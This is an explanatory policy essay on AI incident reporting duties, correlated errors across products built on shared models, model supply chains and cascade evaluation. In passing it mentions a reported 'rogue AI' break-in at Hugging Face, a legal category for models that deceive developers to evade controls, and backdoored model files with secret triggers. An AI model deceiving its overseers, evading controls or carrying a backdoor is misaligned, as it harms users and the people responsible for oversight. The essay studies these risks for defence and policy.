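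For deepfakes, the corrected series rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. But GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure, because they reflect programmers' interest in a tool and don't count the use of commercial apps. The full set of rules put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers used their judgement and chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

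A monthly model like this could have picked up the reversal in self-harm responses during 2025, which a comparison of two years misses. But it relies mainly on news coverage, and almost no conversations about self-harm make the news. Mengesha and colleagues' method can also use company figures and surveys, so it seems better suited to private harms. Neither method has a single unit of exposure, like the mile, for a general-purpose model, because its different uses need different units.

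### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the current duties cover few events. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports. The duty does not extend to the companies that build products on these models.

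Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on severity. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This presumably delays these reports too. Mengesha and colleagues add that the two kinds of report go to different bodies, and that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

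California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers have 15 days to report, or less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Members of the public can also submit reports through the office's portal. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law define critical safety incidents in the same way.

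Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the state considered it below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It later asked the state to toughen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

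The millions of inadequate replies about self-harm do not obviously fit any of the four categories either. Even a complete set of California reports would not be enough to calculate an incident rate, because a report need not include any measure of how much people used the model. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

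Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected or alarming events before anyone gets hurt, and they suggest periodic, combined reports to limit the burden. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy, and say that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would probably be worth the extra paperwork. But the number of reports would jump in its first year even if the amount of harm stayed the same, so analysts would need to start a new data series then.

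### One fault, many small complaints

Better laws for developers would still miss harm that appears in other companies' products. Suppose 200 health apps use a model that sometimes reads "mcg" (micrograms) as "mg" (milligrams), a thousandfold error. Each app normally gets about four complaints a year about wrong doses, from various causes, and the fault adds two more per app.

Chance alone makes a count of four vary by about two in either direction, so six complaints would not alarm any of the companies. Across all 200 apps, the total rises from 800 to 1,200, and chance would typically move that total by only about 28. The evidence is overwhelming, but only for someone who can see all the complaints and knows that the apps share a model. One company might investigate, add a line about units to its own instructions and close the case, with the fault still present in the other 199 apps. (The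 next section covers what happens when such failures strike the same people.)

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a similar problem among outside researchers who find flaws. Many don't report them because they fear legal action or don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often exists in other companies' systems. Developers also build models into well-known products without the public's knowledge, so it is hard to list everyone who needs a warning.

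Longpre, Appel and 32 colleagues proposed a standard way to report AI flaws, like the one researchers have long used in software security. A researcher would fill in a form that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and could pay rewards for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company, including those that supply data or host models.

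The proposal has difficulties. Publicising a flaw that affects many systems is dangerous until all of them have a fix, and each company the centre warns makes a leak more likely. The centre would also need to know which products run on which models. Counting flaw reports would not measure harm, because a researcher may report a flaw that has never hurt anyone.

A flaw report can still include an error rate, which complaints lack. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend stating how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. If the report on the microgram fault included a misreading rate of 3% for prompts that contain the unit, each of the 200 companies could search its logs for such prompts and estimate how many customers had received a wrong dose.

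## How shared models spread failures across applications

The 200 health apps with the microgram fault share a model, so a user who checks one app's wrong dose in another may well see the same mistake repeated. If each app ran on an unrelated model, this check would usually catch the error. Failures are correlated when they affect the same people or cases in several applications more often than independent errors would. How often this happens depends less on the number of products than on whether their underlying models differ.

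### One applicant, three services

Suppose three letting agencies screen tenants with AI, and each wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of suitable applicants. If the agencies use one model in the same way and make identical errors, all three reject 10%. For 1,000 suitable applicants, the numbers are:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
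|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 300 | 300 |
| People rejected at least once | 271 | 100 |
| People rejected by all three | 1 | 100 |

An auditor who tests the agencies one at a time will find a 10% error rate at each in both cases. The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, so the expected harm is the same if every rejection counts equally. But rejections probably shouldn't count equally, because identical errors leave 100 people without a flat instead of one, even though they spare 171 people any wrongful rejection.

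### The ratio of observed to expected joint failure

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. They proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions without a shock of that kind, even if it is more accurate than what each member would use otherwise.

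In a simplified example with invented numbers, an algorithm spots a strong job candidate 80% of the time, and a human recruiter does so 75% of the time. Each of two firms would do better with the algorithm than with a recruiter. But if both firms use the algorithm, both overlook the candidate 20% of the time, whereas two independent recruiters would both overlook the candidate about 6% of the time.

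Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the concern into a measurement:

ratio = share of people whom every service fails ÷ product of the services' failure rates

A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if errors were independent. In the letting example, identical errors give a ratio of 10% ÷ 0.1% = 100. Dividing by the expected rate matters because inaccurate services fail many of the same people by chance. Three independent services that are each wrong half the time will all fail the same 12.5% of people.

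Interpreting the ratio still requires the services' failure rates, because they determine its maximum. If three services make identical errors, the ratio is 100 when each fails 10% of people but only 4 when each fails 50%. A ratio of 4 can therefore mean that errors overlap completely in one market and only slightly in another.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results in experiments with CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text. Training only a small new layer on top of the frozen model consistently led to more overlap in failures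 than fine-tuning the model itself. Many current products only add instructions to a model, which changes it even less, but the experiments didn't cover that case.

In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) then studied deployed models instead of experimental ones and reported the same kind of overlap.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

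Companies can try to avoid shared failures by choosing different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

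| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer can't judge how different two models are by which companies sell them. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

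Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model and the same job description, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere, however many firms there are. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the 20 firms had picked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

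Using different models therefore helped a lot, but far less than it would have if their decisions had been independent. Random choice is an odd standard for a hiring tool, though, because some of the excluded 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would have rejected. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Shared errors also affect safety testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an error as correct whenever it made the same error. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. An evaluator who scores a product with the same model it runs on could miss the errors that model makes.

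### What counts as too much agreement

These studies all compare the observed overlap with the overlap that independent errors would produce, which can be calculated in more than one way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the method chosen. Garg also worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the 2021 paper.

Suppose that half of the suitable tenants in the letting example have clear paperwork and half have messy paperwork. Each agency wrongly rejects 2% of the first group and 18% of the second, which averages 10%. Within each group, the agencies' errors are completely independent. All three agencies then reject

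(0.02³ + 0.18³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.29%

of suitable applicants, so the ratio is 2.9. An analyst who ignored the paperwork would conclude that the agencies share a fault, but some applications are just harder to judge.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, the method from exam research that Stewart and colleagues applied to refusals. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlations between models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

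Jo and colleagues' second experiment casts some doubt on this apparent refutation of the earlier finding. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the estimate depends on which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share data and design. The analysis treated whatever the whole family got wrong as "difficult". As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models' correlations reappeared. The same thing happened with 40 random forest models that predicted people's incomes. This method will tend to miss a weakness that nearly every model in a dataset shares.

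Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent errors, so we can't determine how much monoculture there is from the data alone. Their difficulty adjustment may well remove too much of the agreement, because it gives every answer choice its own difficulty. If all the models choose the same wrong answer because they learned it from the same mistaken web page, the adjustment treats their agreement as the result of a tempting answer rather than a shared source.

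Under either explanation, 0.29% of applicants have nowhere to live, but the choice of baseline affects which remedy to use. If the agencies share a faulty model, one of them can switch to another model. Switching won't help if the paperwork is the problem, and the agencies should ask for clearer documents instead.

### When one dataset can support several different models

Companies that want to avoid a shared blind spot may have only one dataset to train on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) showed that several models trained on the same data can sometimes avoid failing together, depending on where the errors come from.

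Some errors come from the random choices that many training methods make. If different random choices would often have produced the right answer, training several models, each with new random choices, makes it less likely that they all fail. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a class of learning methods whose results are stable across datasets, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

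Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants has an unusual career history, and the training data contain 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody like that, in which case every model trained on them may reject such people. Retraining on the same records doesn't help. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more records.

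These results are about simplified classifiers, not language models. The retraining remedy would also do little for 200 companies that call one hosted model, because none of them trains it.

### Is a shared algorithm bad for the people it judges?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that a shared algorithm produces matching decisions but doubt that this does much harm. They focus on hiring, where critics worry that some applicants will be rejected by every employer.

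Their main reply is that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if they do, a candidate rejected by the first firm can still get the second job, because the person the first firm hired is no longer competing. Using different algorithms doesn't guarantee anyone a job either, since a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can be rejected every time if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

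Critics also fear that one biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this depends on what is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one is sure to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture might not. If none is that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when a single algorithm is responsible for it.

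Another objection is that people may have too little power to improve their results under one algorithm, or too much power to game it. Hedden and Raghavan find that these concerns about agency can count for or against using one algorithm. They take more seriously the objection that relying on one algorithm loses information. Several algorithms of similar quality can correct one another's mistakes and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. One shared system could get the same benefits by combining all the algorithms, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

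Kim and colleagues' simulation supports parts of this argument. When each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one, applicants who found work ended up at firms they liked better if all firms used the same model. The firms did worse because they hired fewer of the best-qualified people. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job under a shared model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Persistence therefore helps less under a shared model, which is bad for someone with time to keep applying but good for someone who can send only a few applications.

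The reply about exclusion is strong for hiring, but it depends on a fixed number of places, and many uses of general-purpose models have no such limit. Any number of people can get the correct drug dose, so if three health apps make independent errors, more people can find a right answer by checking a second app than if the apps share errors. The same goes for a bank that wrongly freezes an account or a benefits office that wrongly flags a claim. In these cases, shared errors increase the number of people who have no working alternative.

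### Do shared errors reach human forecasters?

Errors could also spread through the people who consult models. A crowd's average forecast is often accurate because individual mistakes cancel out. They would cancel out less if everyone had asked the same few chatbots. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

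Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from earlier research on other data. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Removing questions that the models had probably seen answered in training made little difference to the results.

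The 0.77 figure overstates the models' shared bias, for much the same reason that Jo and colleagues give. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and two forecasters both say 30%. If it happens, both are 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 30 points too high. Their errors match perfectly even though neither is biased.

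To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and the models' answers are often close to the truth. After adjusting for this, Spiro found a small remaining effect that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36).

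That isn't good evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second forecast for each question was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, about two months after the launch. Few forecasters can have relied on chatbots by then, and none had the models that Spiro tested. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models. People with less forecasting practice may well defer to the models more.

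### Model family trees

The debate about monoculture mostly concerns companies that choose the same or similar tools, but products can also share a model through a chain of suppliers without their makers realising it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect several sectors at once, and repairing a model after deployment disrupts the services that depend on it. The 2025 edition found little research on how to predict or mitigate such single points of failure.

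Part of the chain is visible on Hugging Face, where developers often state which model they adapted. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started from 2,975 models used in applications on the site, then used a program to trace the models they came from and the models others had made from them. The resulting catalogue contains 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90%) trace back to 161 root models. Some lines of descent are up to 40 generations deep.

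The 90% figure is a weaker measure of concentration than it appears. Ma and colleagues picked out the 161 roots because each had a large family, and a program that follows family links will naturally collect large families. The figure also counts models without measuring their use, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with a million users. The catalogue can't include the hidden descendants of closed models, and it relies on what uploaders choose to declare. The catalogue does show that a company can switch from one open model to another with a different name and still be using a close relative.

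### How upstream choices limit fine-tuned models

Models built from the same base model can behave differently, because fine-tuning can change a model considerably. The safety rankings of fine-tuned models were among the least stable when Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped prompts and scorers. But a developer who adapts a model still has to work with what the original developer built.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, tested this with more than 10,000 small image classifiers. Each base model learned to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Water birds appeared more often against water, so a model could cheat by looking at the background, which stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race. Training minimised

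prediction error + α × unfairness

where unfairness is the difference in treatment between the two backgrounds, and a larger α puts more weight on fairness. The researchers then fine-tuned each base model on new photographs, with various definitions of fairness and various weights.

Making the fine-tuned models fairer reduced their accuracy more when the base model had a stronger fairness constraint. The base model's constraint also affected the range of possible results more than the definition of fairness used in fine-tuning did. Hopkins and colleagues prove for a simplified model that a downstream developer can undo an upstream constraint, but only by reducing accuracy or compromising the developer's own goals.

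This is not an argument against fairness in base models, because Hopkins and colleagues expect other design choices, including ignoring fairness, to have similar effects. For instance, a developer might train a model to disregard a person's sex to prevent discrimination, and a company that adapts it for medicine might then struggle to make it use sex where it matters for diagnosis. The experiment probably overstates the problem for some products, because the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer and left the base model's learned features unchanged. Nobody has shown that the same trade-off appears in large language models.

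### Where flagged models end up

Suppliers can also pass on security holes. Some model files can run hidden code on the computer that loads them, and others contain a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face for such files and publishes the results. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 flagged models by searching for their names in public code and applications.

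| Where they appear | Flagged models | What uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Starting points for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment-detection model appears in all four places. It is in 449 code projects and 82 applications, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which now use a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues analysed recurring patterns in code that uses flagged models and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or removed dangerous content from it. Some developers had explicitly allowed the model to run code from the internet.

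These numbers measure exposure rather than harm. A code project that names a model may never have been run, and the most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for software tests. Only 43 of the 419 derived models are flagged themselves, though this may be an undercount because the scanner had not checked most of the sentiment model's 24 descendants. The study gives a good idea of how many places a warning would have to reach. Hugging Face can label the original model, but that label doesn't appear in the 82 applications.

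### Evaluating the whole cascade

A failure can also arise from the way components fit together, even if each one works as intended. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed".
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
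3. A classifier from an outside supplier reads all of this and reports a mental-health crisis.
4. The company's server adds a crisis plan.
5. A language model writes a therapeutic reply that follows the plan, and the system files a formal report.

A passing complaint has become an official case. Testing the language model alone would show a sensible reply to the crisis described in its input, while testing the finished chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not which step caused it. Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a cascade and want evaluators to study it directly, as well as testing models and applications.

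Neumann and Singh describe cascades from two angles. A component cascade follows the data as each part adds information, changes the model's behaviour, or removes or reformats text. A stakeholder cascade follows the people responsible. Here the employer, the classifier's supplier and the model's developer each see and control only their own part, so none can easily explain or repair the result. Neumann and Singh propose that evaluators track what passes between components, test the system in different configurations and involve the people who run or use each part. They also suggest disclosing some details only selectively, because published safety instructions can help attackers.

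The proposal reports no experiments, but there is some evidence that such effects occur. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered safety scores partly because it dropped the answer options between steps. Hopkins and colleagues simulated chains of small models in which each supplier explained its own part of a decision. The combined explanation differed more from the true one as the chain grew longer. A person who followed the combined explanation to get a better result would have had to change more than necessary.

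The main obstacle is the cost of testing every configuration. A product with five components that each have four settings has 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations, and an agent that chooses its tools as it works has many more. Evaluators could start by logging what one component passes to the next, as Gringras did.

### How separate products hide a shared fault

Spreading AI use over many products makes correlated failure less common if the products run on different models, as the drop from 75% to about 20% in the hiring simulation illustrates. If they all run on the same model, correlated failure stays as common but is harder to notice, because each letting agency sees only its own 10% error rate and complaints are scattered across companies, as with the microgram fault.

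Current audits do little to solve this. New York City, for example, requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied the combined effect of several firms using the same algorithm. Requiring companies to name the model underlying each product would help, though the family trees suggest that a name isn't always enough.

A more direct test is to send the same cases to several products and count how many all of them get wrong. A regulator could do this without access to the models. With 1,000 suitable applicants, it could easily tell one joint rejection from 100. Detecting smaller overlaps requires more cases. The agencies with the messy paperwork would jointly reject about three applicants in 1,000, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants, the regulator would expect about 29 joint rejections instead of the 10 expected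 if errors were independent. That would be enough to show that the errors overlap, but not whether the model or the paperwork caused the overlap.
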